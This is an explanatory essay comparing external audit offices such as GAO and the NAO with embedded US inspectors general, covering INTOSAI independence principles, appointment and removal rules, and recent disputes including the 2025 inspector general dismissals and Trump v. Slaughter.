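# Legislature-Attached Audit Offices and Embedded Inspectors General: Two Designs for Oversight

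## The two kinds of overseer and where they came from

Legislature-attached audit offices and inspectors general both check how a government spends its money and runs its programmes. A legislature-attached audit office stands outside the executive and works for the legislature, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does for Congress and the UK National Audit Office (NAO) does for Parliament. An inspector general (IG) heads an audit and investigation office inside a US federal agency and reports to both the head of that agency and Congress. Almost every country has a supreme audit institution (SAI), its highest public auditor, such as GAO or the NAO. Inspectors general on the American model are less common. People who design oversight for private organisations also have to choose between an outside and an inside overseer. This choice has lately come up for AI laboratories, the companies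 that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### One set of payment systems, two audits

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, runs the systems through which most federal bodies pay salaries, benefits, tax refunds and suppliers. In January 2025 the Treasury appointed two employees to its team for President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) initiative and gave them access to those systems. Members of Congress asked GAO to find out how well the bureau had protected its data.

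GAO's auditors worked on the question from March 2025 to April 2026. They took 15 security controls from a federal catalogue, dropped one because they could not tell whether it applied, and checked the other 14 against access requests, system logs, training records, sworn court statements and the bureau's forensic review of a laptop. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), one employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau had also mistakenly given that employee the power to create, change and delete data in one of them, though GAO found no evidence of changes. The same employee sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency, and the bureau had not set its security tools to catch this. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations and took no position on the rest.

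Six weeks later the Treasury's own Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an audit of the bureau's sensitive payment systems, addressed to the bureau's acting commissioner. The OIG started from a more general question, whether the controls for granting and restricting access were adequate. Most of its answer is in the report's title, *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (2026).

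That sounds milder than GAO's verdict. Perhaps an IG goes easier on colleagues, but an audit of everyday controls also tends to look better than an audit of one hurried exception to them, and we can't tell from the titles which explanation is right. The findings seem to agree. A Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter to the Treasury that July compared the two audits and treated the IG's work as corroborating GAO's. The letter also described a second DOGE employee, who had no login but could look over the shoulders of bureau staff and ask them for any payment data they wanted to see. The bureau could not list what that person had seen.

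GAO gave Congress a detailed account of what happened when a particular group of users arrived, and the IG assessed the controls around the systems for the official who runs them. Together, the two offices also gave the senators confirmation, from within the department, of an outside auditor's findings.

### External audit, internal audit and the problem they share

An external audit is done by someone outside the organisation who reports to people other than its managers. For a company those people are the shareholders, and for a government they are usually the legislature. An internal audit is done by the organisation's own auditors, who report to its head or its board, and it mainly helps managers find problems while they can still fix them. GAO and the NAO are external auditors. IGs are harder to classify because they work inside the agency, as internal auditors do, but also report to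 Congress, which ordinary internal auditors do not.

All of them depend on the body they oversee for nearly everything they need to know, including its logs, its contracts and the memories of its staff. But that body would usually prefer a mild report, and if it can hire, dismiss, pay or silence the overseer, it has the means to get one. An overseer therefore needs both information from the people it examines and freedom from their control, and steps that secure one can weaken the other. INTOSAI, the international body of national audit offices, has eight principles on how an auditor can have both. GAO generally finds it harder to get the information than to stay independent. An IG starts out much closer to the information but has more to fear from the agency's leaders.

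Auditors in both designs do financial audits, which check whether an organisation's accounts are true and fair, and performance audits, which examine whether a programme works and is worth its cost. In the UK the usual term for the second kind is value-for-money audit, and the National Audit Office's *Who we are* defines good value for money as "the optimal use of resources" to achieve the intended outcomes. The NAO takes the government's policy objectives as given and asks only whether the money has served them well. Under American auditing standards, which GAO writes and IGs must follow in their audits, performance audits also include checks on internal controls and compliance with the law. GAO's work on the Treasury payment systems was a performance audit in this sense.

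Besides audits, IGs can carry out inspections and investigations. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, illustrates the differences with three reviews of patients' waiting times by the Department of Veterans Affairs IG. The IG conducted a performance audit of several hospitals across a regional network, an inspection of a single medical facility, and an investigation of individual employees who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet targets. An inspection is narrower than an audit and has lighter requirements for evidence. An investigation of this kind can end in an employee's dismissal or prosecution, which an audit does not bring about directly.

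GAO and the same department's IG examined its troubled electronic health-record system at different scales. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025) treated the system as a national programme, the department's fourth attempt since 2001 to replace its old one, and concluded that it needed an updated cost estimate and schedule. The IG had been looking at individual wards. A U.S. Senate hearing record lists its reports on medication and care coordination at one medical centre, Mann-Grandstaff, and a July 2022 report which found that an "unknown queue" in the software had caused multiple patient harm events. This division between budgets and patient care is natural, though no law requires it. An IG's remit generally stops at the edge of its agency, while GAO can compare agencies. An IG with a single agency to watch could not, for example, compile GAO's High Risk List. Third Way's *Fraud Watchdogs*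 notes that this list, which names the federal programmes most open to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, is among GAO's best-known products.

### The faults that each office was meant to cure

Until 1921, a comptroller and six auditors in the Treasury checked the US government's accounts, with some powers that went back to 1789. In the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, Congress abolished their posts and moved their staff, records and duties to a new General Accounting Office in the legislative branch, "independent of the executive departments". The head of the office was called the Comptroller General.

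Concern about the auditors' position was only part of the reason. The same Act gave the President much more authority over drawing up the federal budget and a Bureau of the Budget to help him, and the Congressional Research Service's 2008 history, *GAO*, describes the new audit office as Congress's counterweight. President Woodrow Wilson had vetoed an earlier bill because he objected to how Congress could remove the Comptroller General.

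The Act gave the Comptroller General broad power to investigate "all matters relating to the receipt, disbursement, and application of public funds", but performance audit as GAO now does it came later. In 1946 Congress told the office to analyse whether agencies were spending economically and efficiently, and in 1970 it strengthened the office's duty to evaluate programmes. The office became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, a name that better described the work its staff were already doing.

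Britain's Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 had earlier created a Comptroller and Auditor General (C&AG) to examine departments' accounts and report on them to the House of Commons. By the 1970s critics complained that the auditor did not seem separate enough from the government, and that no statute expressly covered the value-for-money work his staff had taken up. The National Audit Act 1983 made the C&AG an officer of the House of Commons, replaced the old audit department with the National Audit Office (NAO) under him, and gave him an explicit power to examine economy, efficiency and effectiveness.

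That left much authority with one person. Parliament addressed this in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, which turned the NAO into a legal entity with a statutory board, as the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO* explains. The board has five non-executive members and four executives, including the C&AG. It agrees the strategy and budget with the C&AG and supports him in his duties, but he keeps the statutory authority to report to Parliament on how departments use their resources.

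Inspectors general arose from a different problem, the weakness of federal agencies' own audit and investigation units. Agencies had long had such units, and a few had officials titled inspector general, the earliest in the modern line at the State Department in 1959. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, along with weak audit and investigation units. A House committee recommended placing all of the department's units under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that post in 1976, repeated it at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and extended the model to 12 agencies in the Inspector General Act 1978. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act identified the fault as an "inherent conflict of interest", because the auditors answered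 to the managers whose programmes they audited.

This was close to the problem with the Treasury's auditors before 1921, but Congress chose a different remedy. In 1921 it moved the auditors out of the executive branch. In 1978 it kept them inside their agencies, but took them out of the ordinary chain of management and required them to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems. The argument for keeping them there is that people who work on one agency for years get to know it well, and can advise its managers as well as criticise them. The drawback is that an IG answers to both the agency head and Congress, who often disagree. Congress has substantially amended the Act four times since, in 1988, 2008, 2016 and 2022, largely to strengthen the independence of IGs, which suggests that the original protections were too weak.

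### Two classes of inspector general

The Inspector General Act now covers 63 IGs in two classes. Thirty-three are "establishment" IGs, who serve cabinet departments, such as the Treasury, and other large agencies. The President appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The other 30 serve "designated federal entities", mostly smaller bodies such as boards and commissions, and the head of each entity appoints its IG. An IG in this class may therefore have to investigate the person or board that appointed them.

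Seven more IGs work under separate statutes. The President appoints two of them, for the Central Intelligence Agency and the wider intelligence community. The heads of legislative branch agencies, including GAO, appoint the other five. In all, the President appoints 35 IGs and agency heads appoint the other 35. Congress has at times also created temporary "special" IGs for a single subject that cuts across agencies, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now.

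The UK has no direct equivalent of any of these. Its departments have ordinary internal audit, which most get from the Government Internal Audit Agency, an executive agency of the Treasury. The auditors report to the department's accounting officer (normally the most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending) and to an advisory audit and risk committee. They have no duty to report to Parliament. An internal auditor who finds something alarming takes it to the top of the department, and Parliament learns of such problems mainly through the NAO. The UK kept roughly the arrangement that Congress decided in 1978 was not enough, though it also has a strong external auditor.

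### How large they are

Inspectors general make up by far the largest of the three workforces. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates them, publishes combined figures in its *Annual Report to the President and Congress*. The best recent figures for GAO are in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the acting Comptroller General's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The best recent figures for the NAO are in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (National Audit Office, 2026).

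| | GAO | NAO | Federal inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offices | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Staff | 3,353 (full-time equivalent) | about 1,100 | about 13,800 |
| Money | $903 million total budget | £110 million net operating cost | about $3.9 billion, excluding intelligence community IGs |
| Period | fiscal year 2026 | 2025-26 | fiscal year 2025 |
| Source | Brown | National Audit Office | CIGIE |

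The IGs together have about four times GAO's staff, but they are divided among 70 offices, with fewer than 200 people each on average. Much of their effort goes into investigations, which the external auditors do little of. In fiscal year 2025 the IGs closed 15,916 investigations and issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports. Certifying accounts is a large part of the NAO's job. In 2025-26 it certified 413 sets of accounts and published 61 value-for-money reports.

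Both American workforces are shrinking. GAO had 4,324 staff in fiscal year 1995, before Congress cut its budget by a quarter over two years, and its request for fiscal year 2027 would pay for 3,210. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, gives a later count of nearly 3,000. The IG workforce has shrunk faster. *Oversight diminished*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, reports that the average cabinet department's OIG has lost more than 19% of its staff since December 2024, and that five of these offices issued at least 30% fewer audit reports. The figure of 13,800 may therefore now be too high.

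## What the INTOSAI declarations require of an independent auditor

INTOSAI's members set out what an independent auditor needs in the Lima Declaration of 1977 and the more specific Mexico Declaration of 2007. Both favour strong protection for auditors, as might be expected of documents written by auditors, but other bodies have also adopted the standard. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports supreme audit institutions (SAIs) around the world, treats the Mexico principles as the main reference for assessing an SAI's independence.

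### The Lima Declaration

INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* reprints all 25 sections of the Lima text. Its premise is that SAIs can work objectively only if they are independent of the bodies they audit and protected against outside influence. The Lima text accepts that an SAI can never be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state, but calls for the "functional and organisational independence" that its tasks require.

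The Lima Declaration does not define organisational and functional independence separately, but the rest of its text shows roughly what each covers. Organisational independence concerns where the auditors sit and who controls their jobs. A supreme audit institution (SAI) must stand outside the bodies it audits, the constitution must protect its leaders against improper removal, and its staff must not depend on audited bodies for their careers. Functional independence concerns the audit work. The SAI must set its own audit programme, have access to all records on financial management and report its findings every year. A separate section on financial independence says that the SAI should have enough money for its tasks, be able to request it directly from the body that decides the national budget, and spend it as it sees fit.

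The section on parliament is short, and the drafters were clearly less worried about parliament than about the bodies under audit. An SAI keeps a high degree of initiative and autonomy even when it acts as parliament's agent and carries out audits on its instructions. Each country's constitution sets out the details of that relationship. Public bodies with a right to request particular audits keep that right.

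The Lima Declaration treats internal auditors differently from external ones. Under section 3, an internal audit service is "necessarily" subordinate to the head of its department, but it should be functionally and organisationally independent "as far as possible" within the country's constitution. The supreme audit institution (SAI) examines whether the internal auditors are effective and, if they are, tries to divide the work sensibly with them.

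Section 3 does not require a minimum term of office, a protected budget or a right to publish, so a government could do very little and still claim to have done what was possible. American IGs, who have a duty to Congress, already exceed its requirements.

INTOSAI once endorsed fuller guidance, *Internal Audit Independence in the Public Sector*, but its *Professional Pronouncements* page now lists the document among those "no longer part of the official INTOSAI Framework" and marks it as under review, along with a companion on cooperation between SAIs and internal auditors. Guidance from INTOSAI's subcommittee on internal control takes the external auditor's point of view, describing internal auditors as partners whose work the SAI may and should audit when necessary. INTOSAI's framework therefore seems to offer little on the independence of internal auditors beyond the few lines from 1977.

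### The eight principles of the Mexico Declaration

A subcommittee under Sheila Fraser, then Auditor General of Canada, prepared the Mexico Declaration. The subcommittee's members came from countries as different as Austria, Egypt, Portugal and Tonga. The current text, INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), keeps the eight principles of 2007 and updates the preamble. Each principle has "application provisions" that describe what an SAI following it would look like.

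1. **Legal framework.** Legislation must spell out the extent of the SAI's independence in detail. The principle also covers how officials apply the law in fact, so a good statute that the government ignores does not satisfy it.

2. **Independence of the SAI's leaders.** The law must specify how the head of the SAI takes and leaves office, by a process that ensures independence from the executive. The term must be fixed, and long enough for the head to work without fear of retaliation. Heads also need immunity from prosecution for acts in the normal course of their duties. It is hard to square this with the position of most IGs, whom the President or an agency head appoints.

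3. **A broad mandate and full discretion.** The SAI must be able to follow public money to whoever receives it, and to audit revenue collection, accounts, financial management and value for money. It examines how the government carries out policy and leaves the policy itself alone, unless a law requires otherwise. Neither the executive nor the legislature may direct its choice of subjects, its conduct of audits or the management of its office. Its auditors must stay out of the management of the bodies they audit and avoid becoming too close to them, a provision that an overseer with an office in the building will find difficult.

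4. **Access to information.** The SAI needs legal powers to obtain all the documents and information necessary for its work, and the access must be "timely, unfettered, direct, and free". A department that hands over everything a year late has not complied.

5. **The right and duty to report.** Nobody may restrict the SAI from reporting its results, and the law should require it to report at least once a year. The duty is useful as well as the right, because it is harder to talk an auditor out of a report that the law demands.

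6. **Control over content, timing and publication.** The SAI decides what its reports contain, after considering the audited body's views where appropriate, and when they come out, except where the law sets a date. It may publish them once they have formally reached the proper authority. That condition leaves an opening for delay in countries where someone else decides when to lay a report before parliament, and OECD/IDI recommend making this step automatic. The SAI may also accept requests for particular audits. Members of Congress could properly ask GAO to examine the Treasury's payment systems, for example, but under Principle 3 they should not direct how it did so.

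7. **Follow-up.** The SAI sends its reports to the legislature, a legislative committee or the audited body's governing board, which reviews them and follows up the recommendations. It also keeps its own system for checking what the audited body has done, and reports on that too. Nothing here obliges the audited body to accept a recommendation.

8. **Money, staff and management.** The executive should not control the SAI's access to resources, and the SAI manages its own budget. The legislature is responsible for providing enough, and the SAI may appeal to it directly if the resources fall short. The appeal offers little protection when the legislature itself wants a smaller auditor, as Congress did with GAO in the 1990s.

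### What legal force the principles have

INTOSAI's members conceded in the preamble that "no SAI currently meets all of these application provisions". They called the provisions ideal and accepted that an SAI can become independent by other means. The companion guidance, *Good Practices Related to SAI Independence* (2019), describes alternative safeguards and presents case studies of how closely SAIs followed the declaration.

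This was probably the only way to get so many countries to agree. It also means that missing one provision does not show that an SAI lacks independence, and that a government can defend almost any gap by pointing to some other safeguard. The eight principles are more useful for finding where an auditor is vulnerable than for passing or failing it.

The United Nations General Assembly endorsed SAI independence in resolution 66/209 of 2011 and resolution 69/228 of 2014. Both resolutions took note of the two declarations and encouraged member states to apply them in ways consistent with their national institutional structures, but neither created a binding obligation. No international court hears complaints from an auditor whom a government has dismissed, and INTOSAI cannot impose fines. The principles have legal force only where a country writes them into its own constitution or statutes.

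### Audit courts and parliamentary audit offices

Neither declaration requires an SAI to belong to the legislature. The Lima Declaration provides for annual reports to "Parliament or any other responsible public body", and the third Mexico principle protects the auditor from legislators as well as ministers. INTOSAI's members could hardly have agreed on a narrower rule, because many are not parliamentary offices.

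GAO and the NAO follow what OECD/IDI call the legislative model. In this model, the supreme audit institution (SAI) helps parliament hold the executive to account, often through a public accounts committee that reviews the SAI's reports. Both offices can criticise an official's handling of public money, but others decide the consequences.

An audit court, formally called a jurisdictional SAI, can impose some of those consequences itself. It can hold officials personally liable for irregularities in the public money they manage, or for the resulting losses. A case can begin with an audit finding or a referral from a third party. These SAIs are usually outside the legislature, and some belong to the judiciary. They generally keep their auditing and judicial work separate.

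France's Cour des comptes, which dates from the early nineteenth century, has influenced many other audit courts. A 2023 reform replaced its older arrangements for sanctions with a single system for serious financial misconduct by public managers. A litigation chamber within the court now examines the cases, and there is a new Financial Court of Appeal. The Lima Declaration allows for supreme audit institutions with or without the power to issue enforceable judgments, but those without it must at least be able to approach the responsible authority and require the accountable party to accept responsibility.

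Some SAIs have a board that makes decisions collectively and reports to the legislature, an arrangement often classed as a third model. Of the 95 countries in the OECD/IDI data, 59 had SAIs on the legislative model, 20 had audit courts and 16 had boards.

An audit court depends less on politicians to act on its findings, which helps where parliament is weak or loyal to the government. But its special power is aimed at irregularities and losses. For a programme that is lawful but badly designed, a committee that can question officials in public is probably more useful than a judge.

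### How independent SAIs say they are

IDI surveys SAIs every three years. IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) scheduled the next survey's launch for 2026, so the latest available results are in IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023). For that report, 166 SAIs answered a questionnaire of 170 main questions.

IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023), the chapter on independence, turns survey answers into an index based on the eight Mexico principles. The average score was 73 out of 100. Among SAIs that answered in both 2020 and 2023, the average fell by one point. That would mean little on its own, but this was the third survey in a row to record a decline. The legal independence of SAI heads scored highest, at 86, while the adequacy of the legal framework scored 66 and financial and administrative autonomy 62.

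Lagos and Rudloff's *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence* compares answers to a question about how free each SAI had been from interference by the legislature or executive in nine activities between 2020 and 2022.

| Activity | SAIs reporting full freedom from interference |
|---|---|
| Submitting an annual report | 75% |
| Planning and conducting audits | 74% |
| Selecting the audit programme | 72% |
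| Following up audits | 69% |
| Deciding the content and timing of reports | 68% |
| Publishing reports | 66% |
| Managing the office | 57% |
| Obtaining information | 46% |
| Managing the budget | 41% |

Lagos and Rudloff class the last three rows as indirect interference because they concern what an auditor needs for an audit, not the audit itself. A government that can delay documents or money seldom has to forbid an investigation. According to IDI, 74% of SAIs must first send their budget to the finance ministry, which settles the figure before the legislature sees it, and 20% submit it directly to the legislature. About 44% had experienced executive interference in the budget process, such as cuts or late payments.

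OECD/IDI's main text describes a dramatic fall in the share of SAIs with full access to information, from 70% in 2017 to 44%, but elsewhere the same report gives IDI's 2023 figure of 46%. The 44% appears to come from the 2020 survey, since INTOSAI's *Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions (SAIs)*, a handout, presents it with other results from that round. If so, the large drop came before 2020 and the share has barely changed since. The score for access still fell by three points between 2020 and 2023, because some SAIs that used to get most of the information they needed now get limited access or none.

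IDI can assess reported threats to an SAI's independence through its SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism and may publish its concerns. This can embarrass a government, but IDI has no power to overrule it. OECD/IDI count 18 cases between 2018 and 2025, which led to four reports and seven statements of concern. Half the cases came from INTOSAI's European region and none from its Arab or Caribbean regions, where SAIs score much worse on independence. Auditors may be more willing to ask for help where it is safer to do so.

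### Whether formal scores hide dependence

A country could have an excellent audit law and still have an auditor who never challenges the government. IDI's *Global Project on SAI Independence* (2025) largely accepts this objection, noting that many countries have laws in line with the Mexico principles but that these laws are often not enough to keep political pressure out. INTOSAI Journal's *Understanding Contextual Factors Impacting SAI Independence* describes governments that removed heads of SAIs without legal justification or drastically cut SAIs' budgets.

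The survey figures are weaker evidence for the objection than they first appear. In 80% of countries, the head of the SAI has legal protections covering dismissal, tenure and immunity, yet 10% of heads reported undue executive interference between 2021 and 2023. The heads who reported interference may mostly be in countries without those protections. Interference was especially common in French-speaking Africa, where 47% of SAIs have no legal protection against unlawful dismissal. This is consistent with the law making a difference.

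To compare legal and informal influences, OECD/IDI asked 50 SAIs what helped and what harmed their independence. Legal factors made up 57% of the answers about interference, and informal factors, such as political habits and relationships, the other 43%. Informal factors made up 58% of the answers about what strengthened independence. SAIs thus mentioned the law more often as a source of interference than as a source of strength. But the percentages only measure how often SAIs mentioned a factor, and one they rarely mentioned could still be decisive.

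Self-reporting is another problem. The head of a captured SAI may be unwilling to report interference, or may not regard the government's wishes as interference, so the survey could well make the most dependent auditors look better than they are. Auditors also have an interest in complaining about their budgets, but the World Bank index that OECD/IDI cite suggests that the resource problem is real, since only 22 of the 118 countries it covered in 2021 fully met its criteria for autonomy over staffing.

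Written protections still seem worth having, especially those on dismissal and money, but they depend on legislators, judges and officials willing to uphold them. IDI found that SAIs in countries with more impartial public administration generally had better access to information, though it could not show what caused what. Judging how well a rule protects an auditor therefore requires looking at what happened when a government had a reason to break it.

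## Who appoints, removes and pays the overseer

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has tested the protections of both American designs. It dismissed a large group of inspectors general without the notice the law requires, and later nominated one of its own budget officials to run GAO. The UK has had no comparable dispute in that time. Unlike either American design, its rules give the opposition a veto over the choice of auditor.

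### How each overseer gets and loses the job

| | Comptroller General (GAO) | Comptroller and Auditor General (NAO) | IG of a department or large agency | IG of a smaller federal entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A congressional commission recommends names, the President nominates, the Senate confirms | The prime minister proposes with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, the Commons votes, the monarch appoints | The President nominates, the Senate confirms | The head of the entity |
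| Term | 15 years, not renewable | 10 years, not renewable | None fixed | Usually none fixed |
| Who can remove | Congress, for reasons listed in law or by impeachment | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament | The President, after 30 days' notice and reasons to Congress | The head of the entity, after the same notice |

The American procedure for choosing a Comptroller General dates from 1980. When the post falls vacant, ten members of Congress form a commission and recommend at least three people to the President. Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* lists the members: the Speaker, the Senate's president pro tempore, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the senior Republican and Democrat on each of two oversight committees. In the 2025-26 Congress, six of the ten were Republicans.

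The President's role in choosing the head of a congressional agency is odd. In the 1970s some members of Congress tried to take over the appointment, but the White House objected that GAO still performed a few executive functions, and the two sides settled on the commission as a compromise.

The President has no role in choosing who runs GAO during a vacancy. If there is no deputy, the departing Comptroller General designates an acting successor. The Senate has not confirmed a deputy since the Nixon administration, so Gene Dodaro designated Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, to take over when his term ended in December 2025. An acting head can matter a good deal, because the two previous vacancies each lasted more than two years.

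Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment. It can also do so by joint resolution, but only for cause, meaning a reason listed in law: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The President must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house must override his veto. Congress has never used this for-cause removal power, according to David Walker, Comptroller General from 1998 to 2008, in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026).

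In the UK, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* divides the choice of overseer between the government and Parliament. The prime minister must first agree on a candidate with the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, and they settle the pay before the appointment. The prime minister then moves a motion in the House of Commons, and if MPs pass it, the monarch appoints the candidate. Because Commons rules require the committee's chair to come from the official opposition, a prime minister with a large majority cannot install an ally unless that opposition MP agrees.

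British law also limits the pressure that can be applied through pay and future jobs. No part of the Comptroller and Auditor General's pay may depend on performance, and it comes from the government's main account without an annual vote. For two years after leaving the post, a former Comptroller may not work for the Crown or for any body that the office audits, except in a few other public audit posts. This makes it harder for a minister to reward a friendly auditor with a job.

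To remove the auditor, a British government that controls the Commons would also have to persuade the House of Lords, where it often has no majority. This gives the auditor some protection, even though the British rule looks weaker than the American one because the two Houses need not give any reason.

An inspector general has much less job security. The President is supposed to choose IGs without regard to party, for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. He can dismiss them for any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' written notice with detailed, case-specific reasons. The heads of smaller entities must give the same notice, and where a board runs the entity, two-thirds of its members must agree to the dismissal. These rules don't provide for-cause protection, because the law doesn't specify which reasons justify a dismissal.

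Most IGs therefore fall short of the second Mexico principle on both tenure and appointment. The Comptroller General meets it on tenure but not fully on appointment, because the President has a role in the process.

### Why the Comptroller General may not hold executive power

In 1985 Congress set annual ceilings on the federal deficit and gave the Comptroller General, then Charles Bowsher, a part in enforcing them. If the projected deficit was too high, he would review the budget estimates and specify how much to cut from each programme. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. Members of Congress led by Representative Mike Synar challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down this part of it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

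Congress can start the process of removing a Comptroller General, on grounds such as "inefficiency" that are broad enough to cover many disagreements about how he does his job. The majority concluded that this puts him under Congress's control. The majority also held that deciding which cuts the law required, in a form that bound the President, amounted to executing the law. The Constitution does not let Congress execute the laws it passes, so Congress could not give that task to an official it could remove.

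Justice Byron White argued in dissent that this was unrealistic, because a President can veto the resolution and Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to dismiss a Comptroller General against the President's wishes. He seems to have been right about the practical risk, since no Congress has tried to dismiss one. But the majority was concerned with whom the official has reason to fear, and its rule still stands.

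GAO can investigate, publish and recommend, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. Most national auditors outside the audit courts share this limit. It also helps GAO, because an office that exercises no executive power has a stronger claim to be free of the President's control.

*Bowsher* weakened the case for giving the President a role in choosing the Comptroller General as well. If the Comptroller General cannot exercise executive power, the White House's objection from the 1970s loses most of its force. In 2023, Congress ended the President's role in appointing the Architect of the Capitol, who runs its buildings. In September 2026, more than a dozen groups asked Congress to do the same for the head of GAO, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO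 chief* (2026).

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in short emails that cited "changing priorities" and took effect immediately. Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or detailed reasons. By late that year, Trump had fired or demoted at least 20 inspectors general, according to *Senate and Trump on a collision course*, a Washington Examiner article by Kevin Kosar of the conservative American Enterprise Institute.

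The 2025 dismissals had a partial precedent in 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office and removed all the sitting IGs. He later reappointed some of them. A president then only had to tell Congress his reasons. Congress added the 30 days' notice requirement in 2008. In 2022, after Trump had removed several IGs during his first term, it required the reasons to be detailed and specific to the case. The 2025 dismissals were the first large test of this stronger rule.

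Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the President had broken the Inspector General Act. But she declined to reinstate the IGs. If she had reinstated them, the President could have sent Congress the proper notice, waited 30 days and lawfully dismissed them again.

This outcome shows how little a notice rule protects an overseer. The rule is useful mainly because the delay gives an IG time to finish urgent work and Congress time to object, and a court can't easily restore that time once a president has skipped the delay. A president who fears an IG's next report has the strongest reason to break the rule, and he risks little if the only consequence is a judge's criticism many months later.

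Congress could have penalized the president politically by refusing to confirm replacements, but it did not do so consistently. In the summer of 2025 the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, who had been advising the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, as that department's new IG. She may well do the job fairly, but the law allowed a president to dismiss the person investigating a department and replace them with someone from the staff of the official who runs it.

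### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

Some lawyers object to the notice rule because they think Congress has no right to restrict the president's power to dismiss executive branch officials. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The Court held that for-cause protection was unconstitutional for commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

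The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. Because the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single President, the majority inferred that every official who uses some of that power must answer to him, and that officials do not really answer to someone who cannot dismiss them. The majority considered the FTC's work executive because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in the name of the United States. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld for-cause protection for FTC commissioners on the theory that the agency's work was not truly executive.

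The democratic argument for this position is that voters can punish a president for what the government does but cannot vote out a commissioner, and it is hard to hold a president responsible for people he cannot dismiss. The same could be true of an IG who runs a poor investigation, wastes money or pursues a private grudge. If nobody can remove that IG without a legal battle, nobody effectively oversees the IG.

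Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent answered the constitutional part of the argument. She wrote that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal and that the founders and nineteenth-century judges disagreed about it far more than the majority admitted. Congress had built independent agencies since 1887 on the understanding that it could protect their members from dismissal. She also asked why the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should keep their protection, which the Court upheld the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

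An official who wants to dismiss an inspector general (IG) may be the subject of the IG's investigation, or may be responsible for the person who is. An unlimited power of dismissal would then help that official avoid the scrutiny that voters need to judge him. The statute's compromise seems quite modest, because the President can still dismiss an IG as long as he says why, and the requirement delays a president who has a good reason by only a month.

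In *Slaughter*, the Court did not rule on inspectors general or settle whether the president can constitutionally be required to give notice before dismissing one. Presidentially appointed IGs had no for-cause protection for the Court to strike down. A notice requirement is a lighter burden than for-cause protection, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. But those rules concern matters such as how an agency writes regulations, and a court might view a procedure that delays a dismissal differently.

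The Court also left open whether the President can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a department head or similar superior. Earlier decisions had let Congress restrict the removal of some of them. The answer could affect IGs appointed by the heads of smaller entities, if judges class them as inferior officers. At present, a president who wants to remove one of those IGs has to act through the head of the entity, who may refuse.

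*Bowsher* and *Slaughter* leave Congress with few ways to create an overseer who is both powerful and secure. An overseer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, and so can only report and recommend. If an overseer does exercise executive power, the President can probably dismiss him at will, unless the courts find a special reason to prevent it, as they did for the Federal Reserve. These limits don't apply to other countries or to private organisations.

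### The nomination of Eric Ueland

GAO's place in the legislative branch protected it well in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, when the White House tried to put a DOGE team inside GAO, the office refused in a letter saying that it worked for Congress and was not subject to executive orders. The Treasury bureau that gave DOGE employees access to its payment systems could not make that argument, because it is part of the executive branch.

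The end of Dodaro's term gave the President a more conventional way to influence the office. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that handles the nomination, said in December 2025 that it would be a mistake to choose someone "real active in political processes" (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). The same article reported that the commission was expected to start work, but it never met.

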